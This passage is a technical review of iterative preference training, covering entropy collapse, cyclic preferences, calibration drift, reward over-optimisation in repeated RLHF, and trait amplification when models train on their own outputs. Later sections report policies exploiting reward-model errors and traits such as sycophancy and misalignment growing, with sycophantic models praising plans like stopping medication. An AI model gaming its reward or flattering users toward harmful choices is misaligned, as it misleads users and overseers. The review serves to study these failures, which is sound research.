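The expression $\|P-\tfrac12\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix of preference margins can stretch a vector, so it is larger when preferences are stronger. Under this condition, every round brings any two policies closer together, and they eventually coincide. In the A and B example with fully on-policy sampling, the condition holds only when $\alpha$ is below 0.75. The policy also converged at $\alpha = 0.9$, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. The condition never holds when the reference is fully moving.

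The corresponding guarantee for DPO is much narrower. With four responses, half the samples on-policy and the off-policy samples drawn uniformly, it requires $\eta$ below 0.008 even when the reference is fixed. This corresponds to a DPO $\beta$ above 128, more than a thousand times the usual 0.1. Training may still be stable at practical settings, but this theorem does not prove it.

Instability arises most easily when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No response is best, and the balanced policy gives each a third. Chen and colleagues show that a policy near this balance spirals away from it if

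$$\alpha^2+\frac{(\eta\lambda a)^2}{3}>1,$$

where $a$ is the margin by which each preference exceeds one half, here $\tfrac16$. The square root of the left side is the factor by which the distance from balance changes in each round. With $\eta=2$ and fully on-policy sampling, the factor is 0.92 at $\alpha=0.9$, so the policy returns to balance. At $\alpha=1$ it is 1.02 and the policy spirals outward, favouring each response in turn. One full turn takes about 33 rounds, so three or six rounds would look like a steady drift toward one response.

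For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large. At $\beta=0.1$, ideal DPO with fully on-policy sampling would oscillate in this example even with a fixed reference, because the step is too large.

Entropy collapses when the responses have a clear order from best to worst. Preferences are strongly transitive if, for any three responses in that order, the best beats the worst at least as reliably as it beats the middle one, and at least as reliably as the middle one beats the worst. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this. Chen and colleagues assume strong transitivity and that each response does strictly better than the next one against at least one opponent. They prove that with $\alpha=1$ the best response's probability tends to one and the entropy to zero. A smaller step size only delays this.

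This is close to the end state that Fu and colleagues count as success in their theory of self-rewarding training, but the policy gets there differently. In Chen and colleagues' model with $\alpha=1$, an external judge adds to the log-odds in each round, whereas ideal self-rewarding multiplies them. Under self-rewarding, an even split would therefore never change, because its log-odds are zero.

### Whether a diverse reference prevents collapse

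With $\alpha$ below 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy never collapses completely, and every response keeps some minimum probability. Yet they also remark that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because the influence of any fixed outside source is "geometrically diluted" over the rounds. These statements seem to conflict, and the A and B example helps to reconcile them. After $t$ rounds,

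$$L_t=\alpha^tL_0+(1-\alpha^t)L_{\mathrm{ref}}+0.5\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}.$$

The starting policy's influence shrinks geometrically. At $\alpha=0.9$, its weight is 0.12 after 20 rounds. The fixed reference gains weight because every round mixes it in again, and in the limit its log-odds have full weight. So the remark about dilution is wrong if it refers to the reference.

Its practical conclusion is still largely right. The reference contributes a constant $L_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while the contribution of the preferences grows with $1/(1-\alpha)$ and can exceed any constant. If the fixed reference gives A only 10% of the probability, A ends at 15% with $\alpha=0$, at 23% with $\alpha=0.5$ and at 94% with $\alpha=0.9$. A perfectly even reference counteracts the preferences even less, because its log-odds are zero. Off-policy samples do not protect B either, because they change which responses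 are compared but B keeps losing. In this model, a developer who wants to keep B has to lower $\alpha$ or $\eta$.

For strongly transitive preferences with any number of responses, the update rule implies that the long-run log-odds between neighbours in the ranking lie between

$$L_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\eta\delta}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\eta}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest advantage that the off-policy samples guarantee. The published theorem has $\eta\lambda$ in place of $\eta$, which would mean that halving the on-policy share weakens concentration as much as halving the step size. The update rule contains no such factor. The main version of the theorem also omits $L_{\mathrm{ref}}$, although the version for DPO keeps it.

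### Simulations with human ratings

Chen and colleagues ran the model on preferences from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts and chose four responses to each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used the function $\sigma$ to turn the difference in scores into a preference probability. Of the resulting matrices, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 had a cycle. They left out the remaining third, which includes cases such as the one where B was more likely than A to beat C.

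They ran each matrix for 3,000 rounds from an even start. On the transitive matrices, the final entropy fell to nearly zero as $\alpha$ or the step size increased. On the cyclic matrices, the oscillations grew on average, though the results differed widely between matrices. When they replaced the exact preferences with five simulated judgements per pair, the same patterns appeared, but the timing of collapse varied from run to run.

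The main simulations held $\lambda$ at 0.5 and varied the product $\eta\lambda$, so they measured the effect of the step size. In further runs that varied $\lambda$ separately, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy on transitive matrices, for both IPO and DPO. This contradicts the published bound but agrees with the update rule, in which more on-policy sampling can strengthen or weaken A's advantage depending on the matrix. In the DPO simulations, the step size had the largest effect, and $\alpha$ had a weaker effect than it did for IPO. This may be because DPO takes larger steps at the same $\eta$, so a single round moves the policy most of the way.

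The simulations use real ratings but no language model. They apply a formula to four fixed responses, so the policy cannot write anything new, and training on one prompt cannot affect another. The cycles come from the random choice of qualities, so 118 in 7,497 is not an estimate of how often human preferences are cyclic. The judge also never changes, unlike in self-rewarding training.

Wu, Li and Liu found that diversity fell on mathematics and code, which is the general direction the model predicts. Their measurements do not test $\alpha$, however, because diversity also fell under iterative SFT, which has no reference model.

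### Collapse from limited samples

Chen and colleagues' formula uses exact averages over all possible responses, including those with tiny probabilities, whereas real training uses a handful of samples. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that this sampling alone can cause collapse. It analyses GRPO without a KL penalty, using a checker that marks answers right or wrong. All correct solutions to a problem earn the same reward, so any division of probability among them is equally good.

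Sampling breaks the tie because a solution with a higher probability appears more often in the samples, so training reinforces it more often. Lochab and colleagues prove that the expected log-ratio between two correct solutions grows at each update in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. Even if the solutions start with equal probabilities, one will by chance be sampled more often in some batch, and later updates amplify its lead. In a toy problem with three correct answers, the policy collapsed onto whichever one got ahead.

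A solution can then become too rare to recover. If training draws $K$ samples per problem and a solution's probability is far below $1/K$, the solution hardly ever appears, so training has almost no direct effect on its probability. In the A and B example with $\alpha=0.9$, B's probability ends at 0.7%. With four samples per prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding recipe, B would appear for about one prompt in 38. It would be in no preference pair for the other prompts, so the judge could not reward it there even if preferences changed.

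### Recovering from collapse

In Chen and colleagues' model, recovery is easy. After ten rounds with $\alpha=1$, response A has 99.3% of the probability. If the developer then returns to the original reference, one ideal round brings A back to 62%, because the judge's preferences have not changed. Recovery is harder when the reward depends on the policy itself. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies self-consistency training, which samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that agree. This method needs no answer key, but a policy that has collapsed onto one answer earns a high reward for repeating it.

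They added an exploration term of strength $c$ that pulls the policy back toward an even spread over $n$ answers. When the reward is the probability that another sample agrees, they prove that only collapsed policies are stable if $c$ is below $1/n$, and only spread-out policies are stable if $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$. Between these boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting policy. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28, so an evenly spread policy stays spread out at $c=0.15$, but a collapsed one recovers only if $c$ rises above 0.28.

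Preventing collapse takes a greater strength as one answer gains a lead. If the leading answer has a probability of 20% and the others are equal, the strength must be above 0.18. This threshold rises to 0.27 at 40% and to the full 0.28 from 50% upward. Rewarding only the most common answer raises both boundaries. Hwang and Hwang calculate them as 0.36 and 0.77 for ten answers and groups of 16 samples. In their model, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses, but not whether it does.

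Hwang and Hwang tested the predictions on Qwen2.5 1.5B, which answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. As they slowly increased the exploration strength, collapsed models recovered at or very near the predicted value in all four runs. At constant strengths, recovery came somewhat earlier than predicted, perhaps because the questions share the same weights. The gap between the strength needed to prevent collapse and the strength needed to reverse it also depends on how exploration is added to training. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. When they added a bonus for rare answers after this division, some strengths kept a healthy model's answers varied but did not restore a collapsed model. In their calculations, a bonus added before the division has the same threshold for prevention and recovery.

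The bonus also worked on free-form answers, though it had a drawback. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B for 200 steps on 128 competition problems, with eight samples per problem and no answer key. Without the bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess, compared with at most 2% when the bonus was used.

| | Before training | Without bonus | With bonus |
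|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Pass@32 | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved many correct answers that training otherwise removed, but it eliminated nearly all the improvement on single attempts. It also could not correct a wrong majority answer, because it treats all answers alike. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 answers, the untrained model did better than both trained ones. These runs updated the model after every batch instead of in separate rounds of DPO. Hwang and Hwang did not start any of the free-form runs from a collapsed model, so their evidence from language models for the extra difficulty of recovery comes only from single-letter answers.

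## Calibration over successive rounds

A policy that concentrates its probability on fewer answers becomes more confident in them. This harms calibration only if accuracy does not rise with confidence. The experiments described so far measured accuracy, win rates or diversity, and nobody appears to have published expected calibration error (ECE) round by round for iterative DPO or self-rewarding training. The available evidence comes from comparisons of models before and after preference training, two experiments that trained such models further, and models that repeatedly revise their own answers.

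### Two sources of overconfidence

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining and SFT tend to produce calibrated models because of their loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its most probable answers to those questions would lower the loss, and good training should already have made such an easy improvement. DPO has a different loss, so the argument does not apply to it.

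DPO can make a model overconfident even when every label is correct. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a set of two-option questions, and option A is right for 60% of them. SFT on the correct answers would teach the model to give A a probability of 60%. Now suppose DPO starts from that calibrated model, with $\beta=0.1$ and a judge that always prefers the correct option. Option A wins 60% of the pairs, so training to the optimum multiplies its odds by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. The model's probability for A rises to 98.9%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

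Repeated rounds can have the same effect more gradually. In the theory of self-rewarding training by Fu and colleagues, where each ideal round with $\beta=1$ squares the probabilities, the same calibrated model would change like this:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

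ECE cannot go above 0.40 here, because confidence cannot go above 100%. If ECE levels off, it may therefore be only because the model is already almost certain of everything.

Sharpening can also improve calibration if a model starts out underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a fairly small share of the samples. On such tasks, ECE could fall in the early rounds and rise later.

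The second source of overconfidence is the judge. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of a response and added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the dataset marked the response as rejected. Consistent errors like this build up over rounds if the judge stays the same while the reference model is updated.

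The bias can affect training only if the responses express confidence. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, once on ordinary prompts and once with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They measured the ECE of the model's stated confidence on six benchmarks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE was higher in the second run in nine of the twelve comparisons, including TruthfulQA with direct answers, where it was 0.548 compared with 0.425.

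Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration relative to the SFT model, but on Llama 3 8B the PPO model had lower ECE in nine of the twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. Both ECE values are close to the share of wrong answers, so stated confidence was near 100% both before and after PPO, and ECE fell because more answers were correct.

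One of their remedies changes the reward. It scores the response with the confidence statement removed, giving $\hat r$, and then computes

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. Below the average, the signs reverse. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, ECE was 0.046 with this reward and 0.173 with ordinary PPO, at almost the same accuracy. The method needs no answer key, but it treats an above-average reward as a sign of correctness, so the judge's other errors still get through.

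Replacing the judge with an answer key still leaves an incentive to guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. A training reward with the same scoring rule also encourages guessing.

### Models before and after preference training

Pretrained models are typically well calibrated, but GPT-4 was not well calibrated after RLHF. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the first observation of this problem to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

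*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. On MMLU, six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters had an average ECE of 0.062 as base models and 0.193 as instruction-tuned versions. Average ECE rose to 0.220 when the prompt used the chat format that users normally see. Accuracy improved at both steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 points.

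The size of the change varied widely. In the chat format, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421. Instruction tuning here includes SFT, preference training and anything else the developers did, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training. But the number of rounds is probably not the main factor, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models in six rounds and the 70B model had the smallest increase.

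Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models trust an answer more when it is their own. They showed each model all four options, each once as its own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was in each. Average confidence was higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, by 16 points when measured from the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "very high". Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence. The same bias could affect self-rewarding training, depending on how the grading prompt presents the response, but they did not test grading.

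Other studies compare models immediately before and after DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO, and the DPO version was clearly the worst calibrated. But Leng and colleagues found that DPO on another Mistral 7B model raised ECE in six cases and lowered it in six, never by more than about 0.04. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that average ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.101 after DPO, although it takes confidence from a verifier and a judge.

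The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often a model repeats the same answer, which depends directly on the probabilities that DPO changes. Leng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, which ordinary preference pairs rarely train them to do.

### Adding another stage

Leng and colleagues also took the Mistral model that had already been through DPO and gave it a second stage on new pairs. They used ordinary DPO in one run. In another they added pairs that reward high stated confidence on chosen responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. Averaging their twelve results gives:

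| | SFT | First DPO stage | Second stage, ordinary DPO | Second stage with confidence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ECE | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.283 | 0.224 |

The second stage of ordinary DPO lowered ECE in all twelve cases. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points, which explains little of the drop in ECE. However, the preference pairs came from existing datasets rather than from the latest model.

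In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence from the model's probabilities. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". Their results include AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

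| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

ECE fell under both DPO and GRPO, although Xie and colleagues conclude that both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy. If the model was overconfident throughout, the gain in accuracy would account for about two thirds of the fall under DPO. The drop in AUROC supports their conclusion for DPO, because it shows that the model became slightly worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

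Both experiments added only one stage, so neither can show a trend over several rounds. They do show that further DPO on an already trained model does not necessarily raise ECE.

### Repeated self-revision

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured ECE over successive rounds, but their rounds are mostly repeated prompting. In each round, the model comments on its own answer and revises it, while its weights do not change. One variant uses models that the researchers had fine-tuned on examples of self-correction. The experiment therefore does not test iterative DPO.

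They used Llama 2 7B Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and tested both on MMLU. They report that expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose over the rounds. For Llama 2, basic prompting produced the highest ECE, which stayed below 0.7. The DeepSeek model started with a much higher ECE than Llama 2 and remained poorly calibrated. In both models, high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. Fine-tuning lowered ECE for Llama 2 but raised it for the DeepSeek model.

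Some of the increase in Llama 2's ECE may come from its drop in accuracy over the rounds of basic prompting, which raises ECE even if confidence stays the same. This explanation fits the DeepSeek model less well, since its accuracy improved after an initial dip.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which leaves the weights alone and adjusts the probabilities afterwards:

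$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. Developers choose the value that gives the lowest ECE on a set of questions with known answers. In the self-rewarding example above, three rounds of squaring raise each probability to the eighth power, so $T=8$ brings the 96% confidence back to exactly 60%.

Temperature scaling works this well only when training has sharpened every answer by the same factor. It keeps the ranking of the answers to each question, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. On two-option questions it also keeps the ranking of questions by confidence, so it could not restore the AUROC that Qwen3 4B lost under DPO. It does not adjust confidence that the model states in words.

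A temperature that works in one setting may also fail in another. *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (2024) used a temperature of 2.5 for Llama 2 7B Chat, taken from earlier work on other models. This lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%, but the average calibration error was 0.48 on biographies and 0.46 on history.

With several rounds, developers also have to decide when to calibrate. Huang and colleagues used a version of temperature scaling in which a small network predicts the temperature. They compared calibrating once before self-revision, after every round, and once at the end. Their abstract calls calibration after every round the most effective, but their conclusion recommends calibrating after self-revision. Their results support the conclusion, since calibrating once at the end gave a markedly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the other two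 options. Both of those left Llama 2 with a higher ECE than self-revision without calibration.

Early calibration probably fails because later revisions change the model's confidence. Calibrating after every round also ends with a calibration step, so its poor result is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that alternating revision and calibration weakens the effect of calibration.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

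Xiao and colleagues fine-tune a preference-trained model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, computing the loss only on the answer. They test it on new questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. The table gives ECE before recalibration, after temperature scaling (TS), and after calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT).

| | Same datasets: before | TS | CFT | ARC-Challenge: before | TS | CFT |
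|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning was better for all four models on the same datasets, but on ARC-Challenge it was clearly better for only two. It also raised accuracy slightly and kept most of the benefit of preference training. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' responses to the originals in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

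A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions and adds a term that pulls confidence toward the measured accuracy of answers with similar confidence. For Llama 3.1 Tulu, accuracy on the same datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only about two points.

These results cover only multiple-choice questions, and the method needs correct answers, which developers do not have for most chat requests. Xiao and colleagues did not resume preference training afterwards, so it is unknown whether the repair would last through another round.

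The SFT stage that Xie and colleagues added to Qwen3 4B extends the approach to open-ended questions, but it can cause forgetting. When they fine-tuned on the original GSM8K solutions, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%.

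## Restarting each round from the original model

Restarting every round from the original model keeps damage to the weights from carrying over into the next. Two experiments directly compared this with continuing from the previous round's weights. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated human judge, and Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own outputs to see whether unusual traits would grow. Both found restarting safer, but in both, the restarted models had also received less training in total.

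### Four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues studied over-optimisation in a small policy, the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, in place of human judges. Because it could score any number of responses, they could track its scores, which they treated as true quality, throughout training.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, on these comparisons. Finally, they trained a policy against the small reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO. The small reward model always started from the same checkpoint, but they varied three other parts of the procedure:

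| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | newest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward | newest reward model; average or lowest score from all reward models so far; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | SFT model; previous round's policy; a blend of older and newer weights |

They used eight random seeds for nearly every combination they tested, and measured the results on 2,000 instructions that the policy had not trained on.

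### Better reward models from pooled data

Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, restarted policies still had a positive gold score at that divergence, and the small reward model's scores agreed much better with the gold model's. The gains flattened after three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

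Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses, which matter most because training favours them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models, after putting the scores on the same scale. The distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had predicted in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that repeated rounds would fix only one kind of error. Fresh comparisons correct a reward model's errors on responses unlike those it was trained on. But selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, even on familiar kinds of response. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent random error that varies just as much, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one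 point better than average. More rounds do not remove this effect unless the reward model becomes more precise. The over-optimisation left after four rounds fits the prediction, though a reward model of this size could also have had consistent errors that four rounds of data did not correct.

Pooling the preference data from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all the rounds worked only slightly better than training on the newest 1,000, so most of the benefit probably came from the number of comparisons rather than their age. Wolf and colleagues did not try collecting 4,000 new comparisons in one round, which would have shown whether old comparisons are as useful as new ones. Pooling also increases the amount of reward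 model training each round. Over four rounds, the reward models were trained on 10,000 comparisons in total, counting repeats, compared with 4,000 when each used only the newest data.

Combining the reward models was less effective than pooling the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) had found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that using several reward models cautiously can counter over-optimisation in a single round. In the repeated procedure, averaging the scores of all the 70-million-parameter reward models was no better than using the newest one, possibly because the models had learned from different rounds' data and the older ones were less accurate on the current policy's responses. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the average or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

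*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a risk that remains even when the reward model is retrained. The policy generates the responses that the next reward model learns from, so changing the policy also changes future rewards. In principle, this feedback could steer the reward model toward its own errors. The two reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiment still came closer together, but the judge was a fixed model that gave consistent answers.

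### Why continued policies failed to recover

Restarting from the SFT model gave the best trade-off between gold score and KL divergence. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised in each of the first two rounds, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Worse preference data does not explain this, because the continued runs used the fixed-size sample from all rounds, and restarted runs with the same kind of sample improved every time.

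Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. PPO cannot reinforce good responses that the policy has almost stopped producing, however accurate the reward model is. Hwang and Hwang similarly calculate that, in self-consistency training, reversing a collapse can take a stronger correction than preventing it.

The KL penalty had very little effect in these runs. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of that size raises the chance that a judge prefers the better response from 50% to 50.5%. The choice of reference model therefore hardly mattered, and the difference between restarting and continuing came almost entirely from the policy's starting weights. Such a weak penalty also makes over-optimisation more likely, so a developer using a stronger one might continue safely for longer.

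The amount of training differed too. By the end of round four, a restarted policy had trained for 6,000 steps from the SFT model, while a continued policy had trained for 24,000. Restarting may help partly because it limits how long any one policy trains. Wolf and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by testing continued policies with shorter rounds of, say, 1,500 steps, but they did not.

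The small policy may be less of a limitation than it seems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found preliminary evidence that larger policies do not exploit a reward model much more strongly than smaller ones. The size of the reward model matters more, and larger reward models improved results in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. However, neither the gold score nor KL divergence measures forgetting directly, and Wolf and colleagues did not test the policies on standard benchmarks.

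### Training models to prefer their own outputs

Roe and colleagues gave models a trait and trained them on their own outputs to see whether the trait would grow. They used seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and "bliss", a mystical, effusive tone. They trained models to imitate either chat responses or freely written documents, and also ran iterative DPO.

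Their DPO procedure, which they ran on Qwen3 4B Instruct, went like this:

1. Train the initial model on 100 preference pairs, with an example of the trait as the chosen response and the initial model's own response as the rejected one. The result is the seed model.
2. Have the latest model respond to between 40 and 160 open-ended requests for advice, and have the initial model respond to the same requests.
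3. Run DPO for one pass, with the latest model's responses as chosen and the initial model's as rejected.
4. Treat the result as the latest model and go back to step 2.

Step 3 starts from the latest model in the continued version and from the initial model in the restarted version. In both versions, the starting model also serves as the reference model.

After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 prompts, from 1 to 100, for how strongly they expressed the trait. If $s(M_j)$ is the average score after round $j$, a run counts as amplification when

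$$\max_{j\ge4}\,\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\mathrm{seed}})\big]\ge15.$$

A seed model that scores 40 must therefore reach 55 in the fourth round or later. One such round is enough, even if the score then falls. Roe and colleagues chose a 15-point threshold to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. The rule cannot detect growth in a seed model that already scores above 85.

| Training | Each round starts from | What happened to the traits |
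|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat responses | initial model | mostly stayed the same or faded, with rare growth |
| Imitating documents | initial model | grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Imitating documents | previous round's model | no significant growth on Qwen3 4B |
| DPO | previous round's model | bliss grew strongly, lucky in most settings, misanthropy moderately, misalignment very little |
| DPO | initial model | little or no growth in lucky or misanthropy |

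The rare growth under imitation was easily lost. With 24 seed examples, the lucky trait grew in some runs, but with 26 it almost disappeared. When Roe and colleagues repeated cases of growth in chat training with new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew again in only one of 170.

These results suggest that continuing from old weights is not enough to cause steady growth. Imitation training teaches a model to copy the previous model's responses, so it usually shows the trait no more strongly than that model did. DPO instead widens the difference between the latest model and the initial one.

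### A simple model of trait growth

The effect of restarting follows from a short calculation. Let $t_j$ be how much more strongly the model expresses the trait after round $j$ than the initial model does. The chosen and rejected responses in the next round then differ by $t_j$ on average. Suppose that DPO moves the model by a fraction $k$ of this difference. Then

$$t_{j+1}=(1+k)\,t_j\ \text{ when continuing},\qquad t_{j+1}=k\,t_j\ \text{ when restarting}.$$

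With $k=0.3$ and a starting strength of 1, the trait reaches 2.9 after four continued rounds and falls below 0.01 after four restarted ones. The trait grows under continued training for any positive $k$, but under restarting it grows only if $k$ is above 1. In that case, a single round makes the trait stronger in the initial model than it was in the model whose responses it learns from.

The model leaves out many things, including the upper limit on the score, but it fits the one exception. Roe and colleagues saw the trait grow in restarted DPO only when they kept the learning rate constant and used a large dataset in each round, both of which increase the effect of a round. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second round. They also tried much higher learning rates, which mostly made the restarted models incoherent without amplifying the trait much.

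A restart therefore protects less when each round is long enough for the new model to reproduce the previous model's behaviour. In the chat experiments, traits persisted through imitation, because the responses that carried them stayed in the training data after the old weights were discarded. With 250 or 1,000 sampled responses per round, bliss stayed about equally strong even though every round began from the initial model. Given enough data, traits could last for at least 20 rounds.

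In their restarted runs, Roe and colleagues also reset the reference model to the initial model, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of restarting the weights from that of fixing the reference. Fixing the reference is enough on its own to stop rewards from adding up in the ideal case. They did not test continued weights with a fixed reference, which is the combination Dong and colleagues use.

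### Coherence, sentence length and spread

Amplification under imitation usually made the text worse. A strongly lucky model produced almost nothing but strings of emojis, and a misaligned one wrote short, repetitive insults. A developer would easily notice the problem.

Continued DPO did less visible damage. GPT-4o-mini still rated most responses as coherent, but by the fourth round the average sentence had become much shorter. One bliss model wrote grammatical advice in a long series of fragments, many only three or four words long. A developer who tracked only coherence scores could miss this change.

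The spread of the outputs at first increased. Roe and colleagues measured it with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. They sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated

$$\hat B=\exp\!\big(-\text{average}\,\log p(\text{token})\big).$$

The branching factor is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. In the lucky runs with at least 80 pairs per round, the branching factor rose along with the trait. It later fell sharply in three runs, which also lost much of their coherence. All three had 120 or 160 pairs per round and a weak KL penalty.

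A trait can therefore take over without entropy collapse. This would not appear in Chen and colleagues' mathematical model, which keeps the set of possible responses fixed, whereas a language model can move to a new style with many possible wordings. A high branching factor does not mean the ideas are varied, though, because a model can choose among many words while giving everyone the same mystical advice.

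### A preference for the newest model

Roe and colleagues' DPO experiment has no judge, so the latest model's response is always treated as better than the initial model's, even if it is worse. The next round then reinforces any difference between the two models. The lucky trait still grew reliably when the researchers took the rejected responses from the model two rounds back instead of the initial one.

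A real judge would remove some of this pressure. If the current policy writes both responses and the judge has no preference about bliss, the more blissful response would win about half the time, and training would not consistently push the model toward bliss. If the judge prefers less blissful responses, training should make the model less blissful. The experiment is a good guide only where judges consistently favour the same trait.

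Roe and colleagues consider such a case. Users may like flattery, so a developer who updates a model on their ratings could make it slightly more flattering each time. However, the paper reports DPO results for only four traits, which do not include sycophancy. In their chat experiments, sycophancy grew in only a few models, which wrote fluent praise for plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Misalignment also grew slightly under continued DPO, which is another reason not to assume that every trait behaves like bliss.

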